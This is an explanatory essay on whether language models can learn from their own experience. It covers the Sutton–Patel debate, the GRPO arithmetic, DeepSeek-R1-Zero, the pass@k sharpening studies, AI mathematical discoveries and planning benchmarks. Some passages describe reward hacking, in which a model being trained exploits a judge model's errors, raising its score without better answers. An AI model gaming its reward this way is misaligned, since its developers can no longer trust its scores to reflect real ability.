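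Sutton and Patel agreed that new employees become useful by learning what their particular clients like and how their particular company operates. No training set could contain all of this beforehand. One of Sequoia's hosts suggested keeping skills that everyone needs in the weights and personal information in the context. Javed replied that some knowledge can stay in the context, but that the weights still have to change when something basic does. He gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

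The hypothesis gives a good reason why an agent must keep adapting, but it doesn't establish where the adaptation has to happen. A client's preferences fit easily into a written memory, but relearning to walk or learning a new branch of engineering probably wouldn't. Sutton's statement that the weights never change after release also has exceptions. A host brought up the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor, and Javed agreed that it counts as continual learning. As he understands it, Cursor's makers collect data from many users and then update the weights. He finds this inefficient because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else.

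### If the engineers went on holiday

Developers might get around the limits of human data by having programs or models generate more data. Sutton told Sequoia that such synthetic data is "a big mistake". Any program that generates it will describe a small world, while the real world includes friction, motors that wear out, and other people's thoughts.

Javed objects that synthetic data still depends on human decisions. Anyone can write a program that generates data that would make a model worse, so somebody has to tell the good data from the bad. The host suggested using the model's own error rate to do this. Javed asked who would generate the synthetic data if all the engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the newer laboratories went on holiday. His example is a drone that finds its way by echoes, like a bat. To make training data for it, a laboratory would first need experts who understood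 how such a drone should fly, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could do without them.

The host raised a good counterexample, self-driving cars. Some newer companies trained their systems mainly in simulators, then adapted them to real roads, and this worked well. Javed answered that engineers had built those simulators, found where they differed from real roads, and fixed them, so in effect the engineers were learning from experience on the car's behalf. He doesn't object to simulators as long as the agent builds its own and corrects it when its predictions fail.

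The holiday question is useful because it shows which human inputs a system needs while it is learning. AlphaZero passes easily, since the program could keep producing its own games until the training run ended once the DeepMind team had started it. A language model training against an automatic checker would also continue for a while, at least until it had learned what it could from its tasks. But the test is more lenient than it seems, because it doesn't count what people did before they left. The drone, too, would need someone to build it, choose its goal and decide what counts as a good flight.

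### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue these ideas, so both have a financial interest in being right. Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. One investor is a British government fund, Sovereign AI (2026), which says the company is building systems that learn continuously and go beyond human knowledge. Another is Sequoia, which hosts Sutton and Javed's podcast. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes a "superlearner" meant to discover everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation.

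*The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ineffable's agents are to learn in simulated worlds. This is in tension with the big world hypothesis. If every simulation is tiny compared with reality, as Sutton says, Ineffable's are too, and Javed could ask who would build them without Silver's engineers. Silver would need simulations rich enough that what an agent learns in them remains useful outside.

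Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, they aim to develop algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data, and eventually an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts. Javed admits that with current technology, just keeping a trillion weights in memory would probably take more power than that. He thinks five to ten years of progress could make the goal possible.

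Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes Sutton's design for an agent that keeps learning in every component and continually forms new abstractions. The agent would pick out features of its experience that seem important, set itself the task of bringing each one about, learn what happens when it succeeds, and plan with that knowledge. If this worked, people would no longer have to supply the intermediate tasks. The design depends on networks that can keep learning without forgetting, which Sutton considers a solvable problem.

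Neither company appears to have published results as of early October 2026. Ineffable had no product in September, and BetaKit described Oak Lab at its launch as in its earliest stages. Sutton has become less satisfied with existing tools. In 2025 he and Silver considered the available technology a strong enough foundation, given the right algorithms, but when he launched Oak Lab he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas.

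### Must a learner start from nothing?

Patel's main reply to Sutton was that learning from experience could begin with a language model. Imitation gives the model a good prior, or reasonable first guesses about how to approach a problem. It will then get some answers right, and training can reward those. Without that prior, a learner guessing at random on the route-finding map with ten junctions would almost never earn a reward.

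Sutton rejected the claim that imitation gives language models a prior. He argued that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, and that there is no truth for a language model's beliefs to be about. His objection seems wrong once someone adds a reward. An agent that has to get a parcel to London might start out believing, from its training text, that the Dieppe ferry takes trucks. It can test that belief by trying to book a place and seeing whether the booking goes through.

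Sutton's other answer draws on the history of AI. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He told Patel that nothing in principle prevents researchers from starting with human knowledge and adding learning later, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He guesses that people become too attached to the knowledge they put in. His best example is AlphaZero, which became stronger than AlphaGo without any human games, but few tasks allow random attempts to be scored as reliably as chess does. Sutton also said the lesson is an observation about 70 years of research and need not hold for the next 70.

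The two also disagree about how children learn. Patel thinks they learn a great deal by imitation, and cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic. Sutton accepts Henrich's account, but regards such cultural learning as a thin layer over the trial and error that people share with squirrels. Infants wave their arms and move their eyes without any examples of which muscles to use. Javed adds that even a child who hears the word "Paris" can't copy the speaker's muscle movements, because the same movements in a different mouth would produce a different sound. This is a good argument about robots, which have to discover how their own bodies work, but a weaker one about language models, because their actions are tokens they can copy exactly from people.

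In the 2026 podcast, Sutton and Javed were more accommodating. Sutton said prior knowledge and learning should work together. Javed said developers can do as much pretraining as they like, but he objects to stopping the learning when people begin to use the model. He doubts that a laboratory could simply switch learning back on in an existing model, and would train a new one from scratch with methods that prepare it to keep learning. The new model could still start with human text, which puts him closer to Patel than to Ineffable on this point.

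## The case that reinforcement learning supplies the missing feedback

Developers already train reasoning models roughly as Patel proposes, by starting with a language model and then letting it learn from rewards. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists possible reward signals, including correct answers, passed tests, valid proofs and simulator scores. Defenders of language models see this as the feedback loop that sceptics say is missing, because the model's weights change in response to its own attempts and nobody has to rate those attempts.

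### Eight plans for one parcel

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Say the task is a parcel puzzle with several trucks and cities, and the verifier is a program that checks plans. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, here eight plans. They differ because the program that picks each token does so partly at random.
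2. The verifier gives each plan a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the plan is valid and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group and computes an "advantage":

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

4. It then shifts the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

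If two of the eight plans are valid, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ, is 0.433. Each valid plan gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each invalid plan gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58.

Two brakes stop a single round from changing the model too much. In the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and training tries to increase

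$$\min\left(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right)$$

The "clip" function limits values to the given range. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a valid plan had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% in that round does not improve the training objective further. A penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself also limits how much the model changes.

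Older methods trained a second network to forecast the reward, much like Sutton's value function $V$. GRPO saves memory by using the average reward of a group of answers to the same question as the forecast. But it needs more answers to each question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, because an answer's advantage is measured only against the other answers in its group.

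If the eight plans are all invalid or all valid, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle.

| Valid plans out of 8 | Advantage of a valid plan | Advantage of an invalid plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

This is why a model learns most from tasks of medium difficulty. If it solves a puzzle half the time, 99% of its groups contain both valid and invalid plans. If it solves the puzzle one time in a hundred, only about 8% do. Some training systems therefore choose tasks by difficulty. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a model that writes questions gets the highest reward when the model answering them seems to be right about half the time.

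The same arithmetic supports Patel's case for starting with a pretrained model. On the route-finding map with ten junctions, about one in 1.2 million groups of random guesses would include a correct route, whereas a model that solves a problem 15% of the time would produce a correct answer in nearly three groups out of four. Pretraining only has to make the model right often enough for the rewards within a group to differ.

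### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained from its pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base using only GRPO. The team skipped the training on human demonstrations that InstructGPT had used, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They prompted the model only to think before answering and to mark where each part began and ended. A program rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following this format, not for the reasoning itself. It checked answers against known solutions or, for code, ran them on set test cases.

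Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, much higher than the average human competitor's.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training. The model began to check its work, go back and try alternatives, and at one point it suddenly used the word "wait" far more often. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that developed by itself. But some of the growth happened because the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, at which point both the length and the score jumped.

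OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, but the turning point in the dispute came in 2025, when DeepSeek published its method and released its models. Researchers outside the large laboratories could then examine what the training did.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, describes RLVR as "dispensing with the need for human feedback". This is right if feedback means a person rating answers. Of the four human inputs, R1-Zero's training used no human judge for the reward and no demonstrations in the later part of the training data. But people had written most of the text used to pretrain the model, and they supplied the questions, answer keys and test cases. The DeepSeek team also decided how long to train.

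DeepSeek soon reintroduced some human input, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at ordinary writing. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, it added thousands of conversational examples, a reward for sticking to one language, and two reward models. One learned to judge helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers compared by another language model, and the other learned to judge safety from 106,000 labelled answers. The language reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems, but people preferred to read the result. DeepSeek used the preference rewards from the reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the answers getting better.

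### Does the training add anything new?

The main objection to RLVR is that it only makes the pretrained "base" model more reliable at what it can already do. If the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and the trained model solves it every time, training may only have taught the model to choose the right approach from those it already had.

Researchers test this by giving both models many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

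$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With a $p$ of 1%, pass@1 is 1%, pass@100 is 63% and pass@256 is 92%. Averaged over many problems, pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k for a large $k$ measures how many problems are within its reach. A model can get better at one and worse at the other, as in this made-up case with two problems:

| | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one try | 10% | 80% |
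| Chance of solving problem B in one try | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 5.5% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On mathematics problems, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. They ran similar comparisons on code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

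A model with hundreds of attempts could sometimes hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model solved 25 of these hard cases, and for 24 of them it produced at least one correct line of reasoning. Luck is an even less likely explanation for the programming results, because a guessed program almost never passes every test.

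They also followed one model through training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 kept falling. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did expand the range of problems the base model could solve. This fits the sceptics' view that new abilities come from outside the model. But the teacher in that experiment was DeepSeek-R1, which gained much of its own skill through reinforcement learning.

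Yue and colleagues tested fairly short training runs and left open whether more training would change the outcome. NVIDIA's researchers took up that question later in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They reported that many more training steps could push a model past its base model's limits. NVIDIA also says that such training plateaus, and it developed another method, BroRL, to get past the plateaus. Because NVIDIA was assessing its own method, its claim carries less weight than a test by an outside group would.

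*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) traces the limit to the zero-of-eight problem, in which the tasks that most require new ways of reasoning produce no reward because the model never solves them. A curriculum that moves from easier to harder tasks could get around this, and the study argues that it does take models beyond what the base model can do. The study's test is sensible because it checks whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't solve in the same large number of attempts.

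In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested which words account for the gain from reinforcement learning. They gave 120 AIME problems to a base model with 4 billion weights and to a version they had trained with GRPO. The base model averaged 10.0% and the trained version 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. The base model still wrote 96% of the text, and its score rose to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from training.

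The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that one word recovered 35% of the gain. The later choices mattered more. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit. The "wait" that impressed DeepSeek's team is probably more a sign of better reasoning than a cause of it.

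Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening directly, using a sampling method that makes the base model's likelier answers even more likely without any training. If a model had two possible answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, their setting would change these to about 84% and 16%. On an easier test, the method raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RLVR. It didn't consistently improve scores on the AIME problems. The sampler often failed to finish within the length limit, so another form of sharpening might still do better.

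The result shows that "sharpening" can mean raising the probability of answers the model was already likely to give, or of answers a verifier accepts. Only the second uses information from outside the model. The experiment suggests that RLVR does the second, mainly by changing a small number of decisions. It also supports part of what Yue and colleagues found. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, so training had reduced the variety of the model's answers.

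Reinforcement learning can teach a model something even when the base model could already have found the answer. Suppose a proof requires 20 correct choices in a row, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will find the proof about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises the chance of getting each choice right to 90%, the model will find the proof in about one attempt out of eight. AlphaZero is an even stronger example. Its untrained network gave every legal chess move some chance, so it could in principle have played any game that the trained network later played, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaZero learned nothing.

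The objection still matters for the feedback thesis because it suggests that ordinary RLVR runs, at least on the small and medium-sized models that researchers can study, make a model more reliable within a range that human text has largely set. In the 20-choice example, the model would almost never earn a reward on the proof itself, so it would have to learn the choices on shorter problems first, and somebody has to provide those. Reliability may still be what matters to users. If they have a verifier, they can let a base model try 256 times and keep the attempt that passes, but someone who sends a real truck to Dieppe gets only one attempt.

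### One verdict at the end

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has a different complaint about reinforcement learning. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he compared it to sucking supervision through a straw, because a model may write for a long time and then get a single verdict, right or wrong, which training applies to everything it wrote.

The numbers support his claim. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. If the model succeeds one time in a hundred, a verdict carries 0.08 bits. In a single step of R1-Zero's training, 512 answers could total nearly 17 million tokens, while the verdicts on their correctness contained at most 512 bits. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets a correction at every token.

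A single verdict on a whole plan also doesn't show which steps were good. Suppose a model's plan sends the parcel by truck to Dieppe, where the ferry has no room for trucks, and then reroutes the truck through the tunnel. The parcel arrives, so training makes every step more likely, including the detour. If a plan fails only at the last step, training makes its sensible steps less likely too. Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel out, because sensible steps appear more often in successful plans. This is partly why the method needs so many attempts.

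One reply is to reward each step of the reasoning. A "process reward model" is a second network that scores these steps, so a bad step could lose marks even when the final answer is correct. *DeepSeekMath* had already compared rewards for outcomes with rewards for steps. But the scoring network makes mistakes, and a model in training will learn to exploit them. Karpathy described a case in which a language model acting as judge gave full marks to an answer that trailed off into nonsense. DeepSeek's team refused to use any neural reward model for R1-Zero's reasoning, whether it scored outcomes or steps, because they had seen such models suffer from reward hacking in long training runs. They chose a reward signal that carried less information but was harder to cheat.

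Denser checks avoid part of this trade-off when software can perform them. A test suite can show which of a program's functions fail, and the proof checker Lean can identify the line where a proof fails. Both kinds of feedback can be detailed and reliable, but they require a precise definition of what counts as correct, so a wedding plan or a business strategy would still need a less reliable judge.

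The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests another reply. If most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from changing about 4% of the tokens, a model that learned the rest in pretraining may not need much more information. Although one bit per attempt would be far too little to learn a language from scratch, it could be enough to learn when to check one's work.

Karpathy's complaint is therefore mostly about inefficiency. R1-Zero did learn from a single verdict per attempt, but it needed millions of attempts, each of which took only computing time. Where attempts are slow or expensive, as in drug trials, a system has to learn far more from each one than it would with GRPO.

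### What systems with a verifier have discovered

If reinforcement learning and automatic checks supply useful feedback, systems that use them should sometimes find results that aren't in human data. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where a proof checker can check whether a result is correct.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with a search like AlphaZero's. It trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean, and each proof that Lean accepted reinforced the steps that led to it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Two outside mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, scored its answers. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, far longer than contestants get. The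 result shows that a system can learn to prove things from its own attempts, but it isn't a discovery, because Olympiad problems have known solutions.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, did make discoveries. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the new version, and the best programs go into a database that the model draws on for its next proposals. The feedback is kept in this written record, and the model's weights never change. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work needs. Anyone can confirm this by working through the algebra. Google also says that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, but outsiders can't check this internal figure.

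By the summer of 2026, AI companies were announcing solutions to open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine reports that many mathematicians saw these results as a phase transition in what AI can do. But such announcements are hard to interpret. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results by its model Astra, with proofs in Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that Lean can show that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten had been peer reviewed at that point.

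The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tom Adamczewski of the research institute Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, set out to measure one. Bloom runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, and he had criticized their use as a measure of AI because many were obscure and turned out to be easy. For this benchmark, he picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal.

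Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had mathematical software and a library of papers, but no internet access and no human help. To succeed, it had to write a proof or disproof in Lean. A separate program then confirmed that the submission proved exactly the stated conjecture, used only the standard axioms, and passed a fresh check in Lean. Bloom reviewed the team's machine-generated formal statements.

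A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
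| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different sum. If you want $n$ numbers with this property, how small can the largest one be? With powers of two, it is half of $2^n$. Mathematicians had got it down to about 22% of $2^n$, and Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed share of $2^n$. Astra showed that it can be made smaller than any fixed share if $n$ is large enough.

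These are the best-checked results of the group. People outside OpenAI chose the problems in advance, ran the model and reported the failures. The solutions couldn't have come from the training data, because none existed. Adamczewski and Bloom add that a solution to an open problem may still be mostly a new arrangement of known ideas, and that experts will need time to tell. The success rate was low. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems produced nothing. But Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. For an earlier AI result on another Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

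The September figures were soon out of date. In early October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the manuscripts, all from the part without Lean proofs. The Lean proofs are much more reliable than the rest of the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through this release. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. This larger claim is harder to assess because a forum post cannot replace a review by specialists, and the proof would be the joint work of a person and a model.

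These discoveries weaken one version of the sharpening objection. Even if RLVR can't take a model beyond its base model's reach, that reach evidently includes results people haven't worked out, since a long chain of familiar steps can end in a new theorem. The discoveries are much weaker evidence about how the models acquired this ability. Epoch didn't test Astra's base model, so its runs can't separate the contribution of reinforcement learning from that of pretraining. Astra also didn't have to learn anything lasting during an attempt, because it could read Lean's error messages in its context and try again.

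They also come from mathematics, where Sutton had already accepted that a model can have a goal. People chose the questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures whether a system can solve problems but not whether it can find ones worth solving, which is the harder part of much of mathematics.

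## Can current models find valid plans?

The first important test of a reasoning model on planning problems came in September 2024, about a week after OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave o1-preview the PlanBench problems that GPT-4 had done poorly on. It solved 587 of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, or 97.8%. The best earlier model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, had solved 376.

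o1-preview still had trouble with disguised names, but far less than earlier models. It solved 52.8% of the Mystery problems, which use misleading words and on which no earlier model had reached 5%. It also solved 37.3% of a version with freshly generated random strings, where a model that only retrieved familiar plans should have failed almost completely. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found a similar drop in Logistics, from 94% with the ordinary names to 52% with disguised ones. The group had also tested whether vocabulary alone was holding GPT-4 back by giving it a dictionary that translated the Mystery words into the Blocksworld ones. GPT-4's score rose only to 10%, far below what o1-preview scored without a dictionary.

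o1-preview did worse on longer problems, solving only 26 of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. It also often failed to identify problems that had no solution. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full but invalid plan for 54.

Valmeekam and colleagues had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but they called o1 an "approximate reasoner". They also put it in a new category, the large reasoning model, which let them repeat in their title that LLMs still can't plan. The distinction matters less than it may seem, since reasoning models such as R1-Zero are language models with further training.

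They also had practical objections to o1-preview. It cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and nothing guaranteed that its plans were correct. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem in the original set on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each.

Reasoning models also did much better in some domains than in others. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from past planning competitions. The best two, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in thinking mode, solved 63.4%. The models were good at stacking blocks and running lifts, but struggled to plan for a robot barman that may only pour into clean glasses. The problems may be in the models' training data, which makes the successes hard to interpret.

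### 360 new tasks

For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated new tasks to reduce this risk. They extended the study to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. Corrêa and Seipp had helped write Scorpion Maidu, one of the classical planners the models were compared with, so they had no obvious reason to favor the models.

The study generated 45 tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some are trivial, but others are far larger than anything in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. Each model received the rules and the task in a formal planning language, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and the program VAL checked whether its plan worked. In the disguised version, random strings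 replaced all the names.

| Tasks solved, out of 45 | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (a lift and its passengers) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
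| Rovers (vehicles exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering parcels) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total, out of 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner in the test. GPT-5 solved one more than LAMA, the planner researchers most often use as a baseline. OpenAI's older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 solved 20 tasks and none, respectively.

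Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks doesn't make it the better planner overall. With one attempt per task, the lead could partly be luck. The classical planners also have different strengths, and using the best of the three for each domain would have solved at least 253 tasks. These planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, for at most half an hour per task, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of memory and solved only 157 tasks. A model may also return a plan that looks fine but doesn't work, while a classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing.

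The domains in which the models did well can be solved with a simple strategy. In Spanner, a worker walks to a gate to tighten some nuts, can't turn back, and can use each spanner only once, so the obvious strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often unstacked all the blocks onto the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most four actions per block. It even solves the Sussman anomaly, because once C is on the table, the remaining steps can't interfere with each other.

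Sokoban has no such recipe. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, even if this only becomes clear many moves later. A solver therefore has to look ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a third of these tasks and Scorpion Maidu about half. Scorpion Maidu's lead was larger in Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide up the sampling, photography and transmissions.

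Miconic doesn't fit this pattern. Its tasks only require fetching each passenger and letting them out again, and all three classical planners solved all 45, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine. The largest tasks have 470 passengers, so the model may have lost track of them. A fixed limit on plan length can't be the cause, though, since GPT-5 produced one valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps.

The tests required only valid plans, so a long, wasteful plan counted as much as a short one. The results are therefore strong evidence that current models can work out a suitable method from written rules and carry it out for hundreds of steps. Kambhampati had said that models couldn't do the latter. The results are weaker evidence that models can search. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan.

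### What the disguise removed

When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, the number Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell only from 245 to 231. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks than before and DeepSeek-R1 about 40% fewer, while GPT-4.1 went from solving 20 to solving none.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from such drops that recent progress comes from knowledge of the world, not symbolic search. This fits GPT-4.1, which solved nothing without the names. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 94% as many problems without them, so names can explain only a small part of its success.

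Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the disguised puzzles in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of their rules. It could then have used whatever it had learned about those puzzles in training. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Yet the disguise lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it often recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it never did. If its success depended on recognising the puzzle, its score should have fallen much further in the second group.

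This comparison isn't conclusive, because a model can use a familiar pattern without naming it in its reasoning. New tasks rule out memorised answers, but the models may still have practised on similar tasks. If Google or OpenAI used a checker to train their models on thousands of planning puzzles, Kambhampati could repeat that they had turned a planning task into a memory task. But the "memory" would have to include methods that work on new problems with hundreds of objects and meaningless names, and it is hard to see how that differs from having learned to plan in those domains.

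### Smaller questions, worse answers

In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues at IBM (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that even the best models have a very long way to go before they can plan reliably. They asked 1,040 questions of the kind that a classical planner has to answer during its search, rather than asking for whole plans. For example, if a truck and a parcel are both in Paris, which actions are possible? Which facts must become true at some point in every plan that gets the parcel to London?

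| Question | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| What does this action change? | 78% | 89% |
| Which action brings the goal a step closer? | 55% | 80% |
| Which fact can never become true? | 32% | 66% |
| Which fact must every plan bring about? | 29% | 56% |
| Which steps can this plan do without? | 54% | 46% |
| Which actions are possible now? | 25% | 44% |
| Which step of this plan fails first? | 62% | 26% |
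| Which action can never become possible? | 1% | 12% |

The age of the models explains part of the disagreement with Corrêa and colleagues. Kokel and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 or any Gemini model, and most of the scores in the table above already differed greatly between GPT-4o and o1-preview.

The rules of the test explain some of the other results. Kokel and colleagues limited most answers to 1,000 tokens, which may cut off a reasoning model before it reaches its conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 listed the possible actions correctly in 5% of cases, compared with 21% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the reasoning training. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, which was allowed 4,000 tokens, scored 78% on choosing a good next action and 0% on listing the possible ones. A good next action has to be possible, so the 0% score is probably due more to the format or the length limit than to a lack of understanding.

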